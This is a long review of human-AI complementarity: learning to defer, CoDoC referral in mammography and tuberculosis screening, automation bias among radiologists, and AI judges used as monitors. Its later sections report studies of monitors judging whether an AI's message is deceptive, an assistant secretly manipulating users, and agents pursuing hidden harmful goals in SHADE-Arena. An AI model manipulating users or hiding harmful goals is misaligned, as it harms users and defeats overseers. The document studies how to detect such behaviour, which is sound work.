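Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train a single network to diagnose cases and to decide which ones to refer to a human. The argument is that an AI with limited capacity or data can't diagnose every case well, so it should concentrate on the cases that humans get wrong. If the AI first learns to diagnose without taking the human into account, nothing in its training leads it to specialise in those cases.

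Mozannar and Sontag's method treats "refer" as one more possible answer. Each training example consists of a case, its true answer and the human's decision. Training rewards the network for putting weight on the true answer, and also on "refer" if the human was right. They prove that the ideal network refers a case when the human is at least as likely to be right as the AI's best answer.

The three bands show why this works. With two possible answers, the ideal weights in band 2 are proportional to 75 for the more likely answer, 25 for the other and 90 for "refer". Dividing by their sum gives 39%, 13% and 47%, so the network refers the case. In band 3, the weights are 98, 2 and 95, which give 50%, 1% and 49%, so the AI decides. In band 1, the best answer and "refer" tie. Adding a small penalty for each human reading, which the method allows, would leave those cases with the AI.

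The alternative to joint training is to train one model to make the diagnosis and another to predict the human's accuracy, then compare their confidence. In theory this leads to the same rule, but it tends to need more data. Mozannar and Sontag tested both methods on small photographs of ten kinds of object, with a simulated human who recognised five kinds perfectly and guessed at the rest. With 2,000 training images, joint training reached 70.1% accuracy and comparing confidence reached 62.3%. On chest X-rays, with a simulated radiologist, joint training raised the best AUC by 0.016 to 0.043, depending on the finding.

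Another test used real labels from crowd workers, who were right about 95.2% of the time. Only 5,000 of the training images had these labels, so the team trained a model to predict human errors on the other 50,000. Joint training then reached 96.3% accuracy, while comparing confidences reached 95.1%, no better than the people alone.

A rule that raises accuracy can still treat groups unequally. In a test on offensive tweets, the AI's false-alarm rate was 0.226 higher for tweets in African-American English than for other tweets. The simulated human had a gap of only 0.03. Choosing between the two by comparing their confidences widened the gap to 0.449, about twice the AI's, and joint training did not do significantly better.

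Later work has filled some gaps in the theory. Some training losses extend Mozannar and Sontag's to several humans. According to *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), these losses have a weakness even with a single human. Training might fail to find a network that would make no errors in combination with the human, even if one of the chosen type exists.

### A test on real radiologists

Simulated humans may make learning to defer look easier than it is, because their strengths follow a simple pattern that a network can learn. In *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, Sun, Strong and Noble (2026) used radiologists' real readings of 324 chest X-rays, made both with and without AI help. No radiologist had read all 324, so the team combined up to ten radiologists into one average reader. They kept the AI fixed and trained only the deferral rule.

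| | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Radiologists without AI help | 91.9% |
| AI alone | 92.0% |
| Radiologists with AI help | 92.3% |
| Learning to defer: AI or unaided radiologists | 92.0% |
| Learning to defer, with AI-assisted radiologists as a third option | 97.5% |

Ordinary learning to defer brought no improvement here. The team suspects that the rule overfitted, learning accidental patterns in a small dataset. On two larger datasets with real human labels but simulated AI answers, the same method beat both the AI and the humans. This suggests that simulated error patterns are easier to exploit, although the larger datasets may also have helped.

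The jump to 97.5% needs confirmation. Some of the best rules used only the name of the finding, such as "fracture", so they treated every X-ray alike for that finding. It is surprising that such a coarse rule could remove two-thirds of the errors when the three options are almost equally accurate overall.

Human decisions are also expensive to collect, and some recent methods need fewer of them. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) describes work by Nguyen and colleagues that fills in missing human decisions statistically and controls how many cases each person receives. The paper's own referral method needs no training. It uses conformal prediction, which gives each case a set of possible answers and limits how often the correct answer falls outside the set.

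### CoDoC: three numbers per case

A hospital that buys a diagnostic AI usually can't retrain it, because the manufacturer keeps the code private and regulators approve a fixed version. The preprint *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), a system from Google and DeepMind. To work within these limits, CoDoC leaves the AI unchanged and learns only when to refer a case to a clinician.

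For each past case, CoDoC needs the AI's score between 0 and 1, the human's decision and the correct answer, but not the images. According to *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023), a few hundred cases are typically enough.

From these tuning data, CoDoC estimates how the AI's scores are distributed in four groups:

- women with cancer whom the human flagged
- women with cancer whom the human cleared
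- healthy women whom the human flagged
- healthy women whom the human cleared

The designer chooses a weight λ between 0 and 1, and CoDoC maximises λ × sensitivity + (1 − λ) × specificity. The four distributions, along with the human's own sensitivity and specificity, determine an advantage function, which is the gain or loss from referring exams at each score. Its form depends on what the AI would otherwise do:

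- Where the AI would clear the exam, the advantage is λ × (the share of all cancers that have this score and that the human flags) − (1 − λ) × (the share of all healthy women who have this score and whom the human flags).
- Where the AI would recall the woman, it is (1 − λ) × (the share of all healthy women who have this score and whom the human clears) − λ × (the share of all cancers that have this score and that the human clears).

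CoDoC refers an exam when the advantage at its score is positive. The next table uses an invented set of 200 women with cancer and 20,000 healthy women, with λ set to 0.5. One cancer then counts as much as 100 false alarms, because there are 100 times as many healthy women.

| AI score | AI alone would | Cancers the human flags / clears | Healthy women the human flags / clears | Effect of referring | Who decides |
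| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 0.1 | Clear | 1 / 3 | 300 / 15,700 | 1 more cancer found, 300 more false alarms | AI |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | Clear | 18 / 6 | 500 / 2,500 | 18 more cancers found, 500 more false alarms | Human |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | Recall | 50 / 5 | 160 / 800 | 5 fewer cancers found, 800 fewer false alarms | Human |
| Above 0.9 | Recall | 105 / 12 | 10 / 30 | 12 fewer cancers found, 30 fewer false alarms | AI |

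The scheme finds 185 cancers with 700 false alarms, and the human reads only a fifth of the exams. The human alone would find 174 cancers with 970 false alarms, and the AI alone would find 172 with 1,000.

In this example the human decides the cases with middle scores, as in ordinary two-threshold referral, but CoDoC puts the thresholds where the human's advantage begins and ends. If humans did no better than the AI on the most uncertain scores, as in band 1, the rule could leave a gap in the middle of the range it refers to humans. CoDoC uses only the score, so it treats two women with the same score alike, even if a radiologist would find one mammogram much easier to read than the other.

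### Why smoothing matters when cancers are few

The thresholds in the German simulation were chosen by testing pairs on past data and keeping the best pair. Dvijotham and colleagues call this method threshold search and show that many different thresholds can tie for best.

Suppose the human and the AI disagreed on only two low-scoring exams in the tuning data. The AI was right about the one that scored 0.04, and the human was right about the one that scored 0.12. Any lower threshold between those scores does equally well on the tuning data, because moving it past exams where they agreed doesn't change any answers. But in a national programme, thousands of women may score between 0.04 and 0.12, and the threshold determines whether anyone looks at their mammograms.

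CoDoC uses kernel density estimation, which replaces each exam in the tuning data with a small bump centred on its score and adds up the bumps. The resulting curves are smooth, so the advantage changes sign at definite scores. The designer sets the width of the bumps using separate validation data. Bumps that are too narrow bring back the ties, while bumps that are too wide blend scores where the human is better with scores where the AI is better.

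Smoothing made almost no difference on the UK mammograms and the tuberculosis X-rays, where there was plenty of data. It did better on the mammograms from New York, where the tuning data contained thousands of exams but only 26 cancers. The number of cancers matters more here than the number of exams, and only the cancers on which the human and the AI disagree help to set a threshold.

### Results on British and American mammograms

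The preprint's results appear below, with sensitivity before specificity. Dvijotham and colleagues tuned most versions of CoDoC twice, once to raise specificity and once to raise sensitivity.

| | Humans alone | AI alone | CoDoC tuned for specificity | CoDoC tuned for sensitivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK, referring to the first reader | 62.7 / 92.8 | 64.9 / 93.9 | 64.4 / 96.5 | 72.6 / 91.8 |
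| UK, referring to double reading | 67.6 / 96.1 | 64.9 / 93.9 | 68.3 / 96.9 | 71.0 / 95.1 |
| US community centre, one reader | 50.0 / 88.0 | 48.3 / 86.3 | 50.0 / 91.2 | 56.9 / 87.5 |
| New York, one reader | 96.7 / 84.5 | 86.7 / 70.0 | 96.7 / 90.9 | None |

The UK test covered 25,856 women, 414 of whom were diagnosed with cancer within 39 months. The best evidence of complementarity comes from the version of CoDoC that was tuned for specificity and referred cases to double reading. It did better than either double reading or the AI alone on both measures. Recalls fell from 48 to 41 per 1,000 women, and human reads fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per exam.

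The published version (*Nature Medicine*, July 2023) reports 25% fewer false positives than double reading, 66% less work for clinicians, and no increase in missed cancers. The preprint's abstract also gives the 25% and 66% figures, but the specificities in the preprint's table imply that false positives fell by about 21%, from 3.9% of healthy women to 3.1%. The 15% fall in recalls is smaller because recalls include women with cancer.

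Tuning for sensitivity lowers specificity somewhat. Per 10,000 women, this version finds about 5 more cancers than double reading and recalls about 98 more healthy women, or 18 for each extra cancer found. Fan's team treated finding one cancer as equal in value to avoiding 162 false alarms, so by that measure the trade is easily worthwhile.

The preprint's table doesn't support its bolder claim that CoDoC with a single reader is more accurate than double reading while using only 15% of one reader's time. The version that uses this little time has a sensitivity of 64.4%, against 67.6% for double reading, so it finds about 13 fewer of the 414 cancers. This 3.2-point gap is within the preprint's non-inferiority margin of five percentage points.

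The AI had not been trained on women from the American community centre. Dvijotham and colleagues tuned only the referral rule, using 8,783 local exams that included 139 cancers. CoDoC found about 12 more of the 174 cancers in the test set than the radiologists had, or could instead match the radiologists' sensitivity and raise specificity by 3.2 points. It cut human reads by 55%. The gain in sensitivity is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 13.2 points.

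The New York figures are based on only about 30 cancers, although they look the most impressive. CoDoC and the radiologists each found 29, and the AI found 26. The sensitivities are also high partly because the follow-up counted only cancers that a biopsy confirmed within 120 days, which left out most of the cancers that everyone missed. The gain in specificity is more reliable because it is based on thousands of women without cancer.

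The UK data also show the limits of a rule that uses only the AI's score. The AI was less accurate than the reader for women over 70. CoDoC referred more of these women, even though age was not an input, but it still couldn't match the reader's specificity in that group. A rule that also used age could have referred all of them.

All these results come from simulations on past readings. Dvijotham and Cemgil call the research "purely theoretical", and nobody used CoDoC in a clinic. Like the German and Dutch simulations, they assume that referral doesn't change how accurately radiologists read. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians who knew an AI had abstained missed more diagnoses and treatments than clinicians who had no AI. If radiologists react the same way, past readings will overstate the human advantage on the exams the rule refers.

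### Five tuberculosis systems

In countries with much tuberculosis and few radiologists, health workers use chest X-rays to decide who needs Xpert, a sputum test that detects the bacteria's genetic material. Xpert costs far more than reading an X-ray. An AI that clears more healthy people at the same sensitivity means fewer Xpert tests.

Qin, Ahmed and colleagues (2020), in *Can artificial intelligence (AI) be used to accurately detect tuberculosis (TB)*, evaluated five commercial AI systems at three screening centres in Dhaka, Bangladesh. Everyone in the study had both an X-ray and an Xpert test, so the X-ray readings could be checked against a test result for every person, not only those who had looked likely to have TB. All five systems outperformed the radiologists (Stop TB Partnership, *The results are in*, 2021), but only two met the World Health Organization's standard, according to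 AuntMinnie's *AI could help diagnose TB in developing countries*.

Dvijotham and colleagues used data on 23,954 people from this study, half for tuning CoDoC and half for testing it. The radiologists had a sensitivity of 89.4% and a specificity of 62.4%.

| System | AI alone | CoDoC | Change in sensitivity | Change in specificity | X-rays that a radiologist reads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
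| 1 | 90.9 / 65.6 | 90.5 / 68.3 | −0.4 | +2.7 | 1 in 2.9 |
| 2 | 89.5 / 62.5 | 89.3 / 64.2 | −0.2 | +1.7 | 1 in 3.7 |
| 3 | 89.7 / 62.7 | 89.2 / 67.7 | −0.5 | +5.0 | 1 in 3.8 |
| 4 | 91.9 / 67.9 | 90.6 / 70.8 | −1.3 | +2.9 | Not reported |
| 5 | 92.8 / 69.1 | 91.8 / 71.7 | −1.0 | +2.6 | Not reported |

CoDoC improved on the first three systems. It raised specificity with little loss of sensitivity, and the share of Xpert tests avoided rose by an average of 6.0%. All three systems were better overall than the radiologists, so a human who is worse on average can still improve the combined result.

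Systems 4 and 5 also gained specificity in the table, by about as much as system 1, but Dvijotham and colleagues do not count this as an improvement, probably because these two systems lost too much sensitivity in exchange. The first three systems gained roughly 7 to 10 points of specificity for each point of sensitivity they lost, while systems 4 and 5 gained only 2 or 3. An AI can make that kind of trade without a human by raising its threshold.

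### The upper-bound test

CoDoC might have failed on systems 4 and 5 because its rule was too simple or because it had too little tuning data. To find out, Dvijotham and colleagues let it refer cases from up to ten separate ranges of scores, so that the rule could take almost any shape. They also trained it on the test set itself, so it could choose the ranges using the correct answers, which no real scheme would have.

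The result is effectively an upper bound on what any rule based only on the AI's score could achieve with those readers. The bound was clearly above the AI's own performance for systems 1, 2 and 3, but very close to it for systems 4 and 5, the two strongest. More data or better smoothing would not have helped for those two, because the radiologists had a useful advantage at almost none of the scores.

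This bound is stricter than the ceiling, because a rule that sees only the score can't pick out the right answer in every disagreement.

A designer can run this test before building anything, using a spreadsheet of past cases:

1. List the AI's score, the human's decision and the truth for each case. The human must have decided without seeing the AI's answer, and follow-up must be long enough to reveal the cases that both missed.
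2. Decide how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one missed case.
3. Sort the cases by score and divide them into about ten bands.
4. In each band, count the misses and false alarms of the AI and of the human, and give the band to whichever has the lower total cost.
5. Add up the results, and compare them with the human alone and with the AI alone at its best single threshold.

If the combination is barely better than the AI, a score-based scheme is not worth pursuing with that AI and those readers. The test covers only rules based on the score, so a designer could still try one that uses other information, such as the patient's age or medical history. Keeping a human may also be worthwhile for other reasons. For example, radiologists looking for tuberculosis may notice other lung diseases, a benefit the Dhaka comparison did not count.

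A large gap is weaker evidence, because choosing the better reader for each band after seeing the answers makes the combination look better than it is. Suppose there are ten bands, each with ten cases on which the human and the AI disagree, and each reader is equally likely to be right on any of these cases. The human will still come out ahead in some bands by luck, and giving those bands to the human will appear to correct about 12 of the AI's errors. So when the test shows a gap, the next step is to use one half of the data to choose which bands go to the human, and measure the gain on the other half.

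The test applies only to the AI version and the readers in the data. The Dhaka X-rays date from 2014 to 2016, and the products have changed since Qin and colleagues evaluated them. *A multi-country head-to-head accuracy comparison* (2026) covers seven systems and patients from seven countries. A tuberculosis programme choosing among these systems would need to repeat the test with its own radiologists' readings.

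## Checking whether confidence finds the AI's errors

Referral failed with the two strongest tuberculosis systems because the radiologists did better than the AI at almost none of its scores. It can also fail when people could correct many of the AI's errors, if the AI is as confident in those wrong answers as in its right ones. The best evidence on this comes from a different job, checking what AI systems write and do. Developers increasingly use one AI to judge another's output, and some refer the doubtful cases to people.

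### Many correctable errors, almost no gain

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items from eight datasets. Some items were factual questions. For others, people judged whether a household robot should refuse a task, whether an AI's last message was deceptive, or which of two replies a user preferred. At least three people answered each item without AI help, and their most common answer counted as the human answer. The main AI was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6.

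The human committees were right on 62.5% of the items and the AI on 65.3%. Only the humans were right on 12.7%, and only the AI on 15.5%. Choosing between their answers could therefore reach at most 78.0%, well above the accuracy of either alone.

The team tried three rules for choosing between the two answers:

- follow whichever party is more confident
- refer the item when the AI's confidence is below a threshold
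- use both confidences to predict whether each party is right, and follow the better bet

Only the threshold rule could decide what to refer before a human has read anything. The other two need a human answer to every item, so they use more information than would be available to a real referral rule.

Shi and colleagues tested 260 configurations, each combining a dataset, a pairing of AI and humans, and a way of measuring and rescaling confidence. For each one they kept the rule that did best on the test data, which makes the results look better than they should. Even so, the combination was on average 0.3 percentage points less accurate than the AI or the humans alone, whichever was better.

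The next table shows the third rule's results on test items, with Sonnet and unassisted humans. Confidence here is the share of repeated answers that agree.

| Task | AI alone | Humans alone | Combination | Ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions that need a web search | 81.2% | 80.4% | 86.2% | 91.2% |
| Cultural knowledge | 72.8% | 71.0% | 74.3% | 83.7% |
| Should the robot refuse? | 78.3% | 84.7% | 79.3% | 88.3% |
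| Was the message deceptive? | 46.6% | 46.9% | 48.0% | 61.5% |
| Which reply did the user prefer? | 53.4% | 46.1% | 52.4% | 70.4% |
| All eight datasets | 67.0% | 64.6% | 68.0% | 79.1% |

Over all eight datasets, the combination beat the AI by 0.9 points, or about 29 of 3,163 items. It gained about 30 items on the first two tasks, both factual, and its gains and losses on the other six datasets roughly cancelled out. The average over the 260 configurations is lower partly because each combination is compared with whichever of the humans or the AI did better on that dataset. On the robot tasks, relying on the humans alone would have been five points better than combining them with the AI.

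The raters were crowd workers from Prolific, a platform for paid study participants, and specialists might correct more of the AI's errors. But the team chose datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%, and rejected some on which it scored about 96%. That left room for humans to help, so the share of correctable errors is probably below 12.7% in routine work. Some reference answers are also debatable. In the preference task, for example, the raters could not see earlier parts of the conversation that the original user had seen.

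### Calibration and discrimination

Calibrated confidence matches accuracy on average, but it may not be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, a property called discrimination. The AUC can measure discrimination if it compares right and wrong answers instead of women with and without cancer.

Suppose three AIs each answer 100 questions and get 70 right. A human who is right 60% of the time, whatever the question, replaces each AI's 40 least confident answers.

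| | Confidence | Calibrated | AUC | Right after referral |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI A | 70% on every answer | Yes | 0.50 | 66 |
| AI B | 90% on 60 answers (54 right), 40% on the other 40 (16 right) | Yes | 0.79 | 78 |
| AI C | 99% on 60 answers (54 right), 95% on the other 40 (16 right) | No | 0.79 | 78 |

A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, so the rule can only refer 40 cases at random, which loses four right answers. C is badly overconfident, but referral works as well with C as with B if the threshold is between 95% and 99%.

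The usual ways of recalibrating an AI rescale its confidence without reversing the order of any two answers, so they can turn C's numbers into B's but can't help A. Recalibration still matters for a rule that compares the AI's confidence with the human's. Without it, C's 95% would exceed almost any human's confidence, even on the answers C mostly gets wrong.

AI A resembles OpenAI's GPT-5-mini in a study by Xu and colleagues, where the model judged whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. GPT-5-mini's confidence differed from its accuracy by about 25 percentage points on average, and recalibration cut this gap to about 5. The AUC was about 0.51 both before and after recalibration. On transcripts from SHADE-Arena, a test in which AI agents may be pursuing a hidden harmful goal, GPT-5-mini was right only 59% of the time but was still highly confident.

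In the study by Shi and colleagues, the AUC of the AI's stated confidence was 0.73 for Sonnet and 0.68 for Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Even these modest figures may be too high, because they pool easy and hard datasets. An AI that was more confident on the easy datasets would score well above 0.5 even if its confidence didn't distinguish correct answers from errors within each dataset. Pooling can also hide poor calibration, because overconfidence on one task can offset underconfidence on another. After recalibration, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 4 to 9 points on the pooled data but 14 to 18 points within single datasets.

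Asking the AI the same question several times doesn't help when it makes the same mistake every time. On some dangerous robot tasks, all five of Sonnet's answers were wrong while all three humans were right. Both sides then had full confidence, so the rule of following the more confident side produced a tie, which it settled in the AI's favour. These ties blocked 39 human corrections with Sonnet and 18 with Gemini.

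### Looking for a better signal

If confidence is a poor guide to the AI's errors, the content of a case might be a better one. Xu and colleagues studied conversations where an assistant secretly tried to manipulate a user. They noticed that people caught social tricks that the AI missed, such as steering the user towards revealing a researcher's email address, but missed technical threats that the AI caught, such as suspicious links.

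Patterns like these may not hold in new cases. Shi's team turned similar patterns into written instructions for GPT-5.4-mini, which read each question and decided whether a person or the AI should answer it. On average, this router scored 1.1 points below the AI alone, a difference that could be due to chance. It improved on the AI by 4.6 points on deceptive messages, though it was still 7 points below the humans there, and it lost 6.9 points on cultural questions.

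Switching between signals also recovered few of the most important corrections. Across the three datasets on robot safety and deception, the confidence rule and two versions of the content router all missed the same 59% of the available human corrections. On the other five datasets, only 3% or 4% were missed by all three.

The team had more success when it could look inside the AI. It trained an add-on to Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, to predict from the model's reasoning whether its answer was right. On safety tasks from the earlier study by Xu and colleagues, the add-on had an AUC of 0.73, compared with 0.62 for agreement among five answers. Knowing whether the model got the same question right on four other attempts would have given an AUC of 0.85, so there is room for a better signal.

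Better discrimination still didn't bring a reliable gain. Using this add-on to choose between Qwen and humans beat both alone on four of the eight datasets, by at most about 3 points. It matched the humans on one dataset and did worse than the better of the two on three. A rule trained on who had been right in past cases, similar to learning to defer, sent 96% of the questions to humans.

### Why fact-checking went better

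Confidence-based referral did work in *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025). The Google DeepMind team had an AI and crowd workers check 1,918 sentences from real answers by Google's Gemini. The AI searched the web and rated each sentence up to 50 times. Its confidence was the share of valid ratings that agreed. When 62% or fewer agreed, people decided by majority vote.

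The AI alone was right on 87.7% of the sentences, people alone on 80.6%, and the combination on 89.3%. The scheme referred 280 sentences (14.6%) to people, who were right on 71.3% of them, compared with 60.5% for the AI. This 10.8-point difference accounts for the entire gain over the AI alone (0.146 × 10.8 = 1.6 points).

Xu and colleagues measured a much smaller gain on a broader mix of tasks. The humans were right and the AI was wrong on 8.9% of the items, but the best combination raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%. That is four more right answers out of 952, three of them on questions that need a web search. The researchers estimate that their study had about a 5% chance of detecting an effect this small, so it doesn't establish that the gain is real.

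The two studies differ most on the cases where the AI was least confident:

| | Fact-checking (Jain), 280 sentences | Mixed tasks (Xu), 122 items |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI | 60.5% | 37.7% |
| Humans | 71.3% | 35.2% |

In fact-checking, the AI's accuracy fell from about 92% on the sentences it kept to 60.5% on the low-confidence ones it referred, while human accuracy fell only from about 82% to 71%. In the mixed tasks, the low-confidence questions were about equally hard for the AI and for people. They included graduate-level science questions and other specialist material, on which lay raters had little to add. On deception, where people had more to add, the AI's confidence barely distinguished its errors from its correct answers.

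The fact-checking scheme also had the advantage of handling only one kind of task, so one threshold could suit every case. Shi's team fitted its thresholds to all the training datasets together, although the same confidence can indicate different chances of error on different tasks. This can't be the whole explanation, because Xu's team set thresholds for each dataset or group of similar datasets and still gained almost nothing.

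Jain and colleagues chose their threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so their figure of 1.6 points is somewhat optimistic. But a range of other thresholds also gave a gain. When people rated the same sentences in a later round, the same threshold gave 90.3%, partly because the raters had had more practice. The gains on web-search questions in the other two studies also suggest that the result is real, though it may be limited to factual tasks.

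### A second AI or a person as the next reviewer

Shi and colleagues found a higher ceiling for Sonnet with humans (79.1%) than for Sonnet with Gemini (74.9%) on the same items. The correlation (phi) was 0.60 between the two AIs and about 0.41 between a human committee and either model. Many designers would still ask a second AI about a doubtful case before paying a person to look at it.

Sonnet was wrong on 33% of the test items. These ceilings imply that Gemini was right on about 24% of those errors and the human committee on about 37%, although the committee was slightly less accurate than Gemini overall. Humans corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets.

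Suppose people see only the cases on which two AIs disagree. If every question had two possible answers, people would never see the three-quarters of Sonnet's errors that Gemini shared. With more possible answers, they would miss fewer errors, because the AIs can both be wrong and still disagree. A second AI may still be worth having, since it costs little to run and raises the best accuracy the combination could reach, but its agreement is weak evidence that the first AI is right. On every dataset, people correctly answered some questions that both AIs got wrong. Sending people a random sample of the cases on which the AIs agree would show how many errors get through.

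Larger panels of AIs have the same problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average phi of 0.39 among nine AI judges. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

If the average phi stayed the same, adding judges could not raise the effective number of independent judges above 1/φ, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The judges' average phi is close to the 0.41 between humans and AI in Shi's study, so a phi means little without a comparison on the same items.

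Different AI models can still share many of their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten AI judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family or prompt style did not remove the shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. Mistakes in the answer key may explain part of this, because two accurate models may give the same correct answer and both be marked wrong. But if the pattern holds, replacing both AIs with more accurate ones could make the second less useful as a check on the first.

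A second AI review seems especially likely to miss confident errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a panel of three language models repeated the wrong answer on 73 of a cheaper model's 84 confident errors. A threshold scheme would not have referred any of those 84 cases, and having the panel check confident answers as well would have exposed only 11 of the errors.

### When people see the AI's answer

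The human answers used to calculate the 78.0% ceiling all came from people who worked without AI help. Shi's team also tested two kinds of help. In one, Sonnet offered up to three possible answers in random order, with short reasons. In the other, Gemini split the task into smaller questions and filled in the answers it was confident about.

| | Three suggestions from Sonnet | Smaller questions from Gemini |
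| --- | --- | --- |
| Human accuracy overall | 62.5% → 61.7% | 62.5% → 64.5% |
| Where the AI alone was wrong | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |
| Where the AI alone was right | +7.3 points | +11.5 points |

With Gemini's help, people became more accurate overall but corrected far fewer of the AI's errors. They improved on items where the AI was already right, which doesn't raise the ceiling. With Sonnet's suggestions, the ceiling falls from 78.0% to about 72.4%. When Sonnet's top suggestion was wrong but another was right, people who picked one of the suggestions chose the right one only 11% of the time on deceptive messages and 16% on user preferences.

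The team has no record of assigning people to these conditions at random, so differences between the groups may explain part of the drop. The earlier study by Xu and colleagues found no such drop. It tested only items on which the AI had low confidence. Two suggestions from the AI raised human accuracy by 17.4 points where the AI was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance.

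The kind of help the AI gives raters seems to matter. Jain and colleagues showed some raters only the AI's search results and selected quotations, without its reasoning or verdict. On the referred sentences, human accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI was right, and did not fall where it was wrong. The combination reached 91.3% with this help, compared with 89.3% without it. Some of that gain may have come from practice, because people from earlier rounds could take part again. In the later round, the search results and quotations no longer made a significant difference. Showing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence as well lowered human accuracy on the referred sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

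## Keeping the human's judgement separate from the AI's

The ceiling assumes that readers judge each case without knowing the AI's answer. If the AI misses a cancer that a reader would have found alone, and the reader sees the AI's answer and follows it, the cancer becomes a shared miss.

In the example with 100 cancers and 9 shared misses, the human readers find 7 cancers that the AI misses. Suppose the readers see the AI's answers and copy its error on 3 of those 7. The middle column below shows the result. In the last column, the AI's marks also help the readers find 3 of the 5 cancers that only the AI would have caught.

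| | Readers work alone | Readers copy 3 misses | Readers copy 3 misses and gain 3 cancers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both find | 79 | 79 | 82 |
| Only the AI finds | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Only the human finds | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Neither finds | 9 | 12 | 12 |
| Human total | 86 | 83 | 86 |
| Ceiling | 91 | 88 | 88 |
| Phi | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

The case in the last column is harder to notice in practice because the readers still find 86 cancers, even though the ceiling has fallen from 91 to 88.

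Copying can eliminate the gain from a referral scheme. In the earlier split of these cancers, the scheme referred 35 to the human, who found 27. The AI would have found 24 of them. If the 3 copied errors are all among those 35, the human also finds only 24, and the scheme finds 84 cancers in total, the same number as the AI alone.

### Missing prompts and false prompts

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a computer's answer over conflicting evidence. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested ten readers from the British breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. Each reader judged the same 60 mammograms twice, first alone and six weeks later with Lunit's AI, while a camera tracked their eyes. The AI put a prompt on any region that scored at least 10 out of 100.

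The researchers deliberately included many AI errors. The AI had failed to mark 14 of the 40 cancers and had put false prompts on 14 of the 20 normal mammograms.

On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. A typical reader therefore found 10 of these cancers without the AI and 5 or 6 with it, a loss of nearly half, which is about the same share as the 3 out of 7 in the example. With the AI, readers also searched these images a little less actively, making 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second instead of 0.47.

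The false prompts did no such harm. Median specificity on those 14 normal mammograms rose from 21% to 39%, so a typical reader correctly cleared 5 or 6 women instead of 3. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one of these mammograms, on which the AI placed three false prompts. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked it for recall when working alone, but only two did with the AI. The prompts' low scores of 35, 35 and 10 may have reassured the readers.

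Both changes are toward fewer recalls, so the readers may have become more reluctant to recall anyone in the second round. All of them used the AI in that round, so the study can't fully separate the AI's effect from the effect of repeating the test. The readers also had little experience with AI support.

The team suggests that manufacturers should focus on reducing missed cancers, since readers can dismiss false prompts. But adding prompts increases reading time, from a median of 25 seconds with no prompts to 34 seconds with four or more.

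*Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes radiologist Paola Clauser's editorial on the study. Clauser warns that radiologists used to a good AI may not notice when a software update changes its performance, and recommends that each clinic regularly test its AI on local cases.

### Who follows a wrong answer

Experience seems to offer some protection against wrong AI suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms using suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

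False alarms may do more harm to beginners than they did to the veterans in Taib's study. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested how false AI marks on brain scans affected readers. Inexperienced readers called the scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but in 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 both with and without it.

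Readers can also shift towards the AI's overall balance between misses and false alarms. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), three radiologists double-read 758 mammograms, first without AI and later with it. Half of the mammograms were from women with cancer.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Radiologists without AI | 81% | 67% |
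| Radiologists with AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI alone | 69% | 96% |

With the AI, the radiologists missed 39 cancers they had found without it and found 16 they had missed without it. The individual readers dropped 168 of their flags after seeing the AI's results and added only 6. A third of the dropped flags were on women with cancer, and nearly all of those were for findings the reader had rated as only mildly suspicious. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues note that a service could use this effect deliberately, for example to reduce false alarms among low-risk women.

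### Second readers who doubted the AI

The second readers in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* were more sceptical. The study covered 220 women with 95 cancers. Each exam was randomly assigned to either the AI or one of five radiologists for the first reading. Four other radiologists then reviewed the exam with the first reader's marks on the screen, and in half the cases they knew whether those marks came from the AI.

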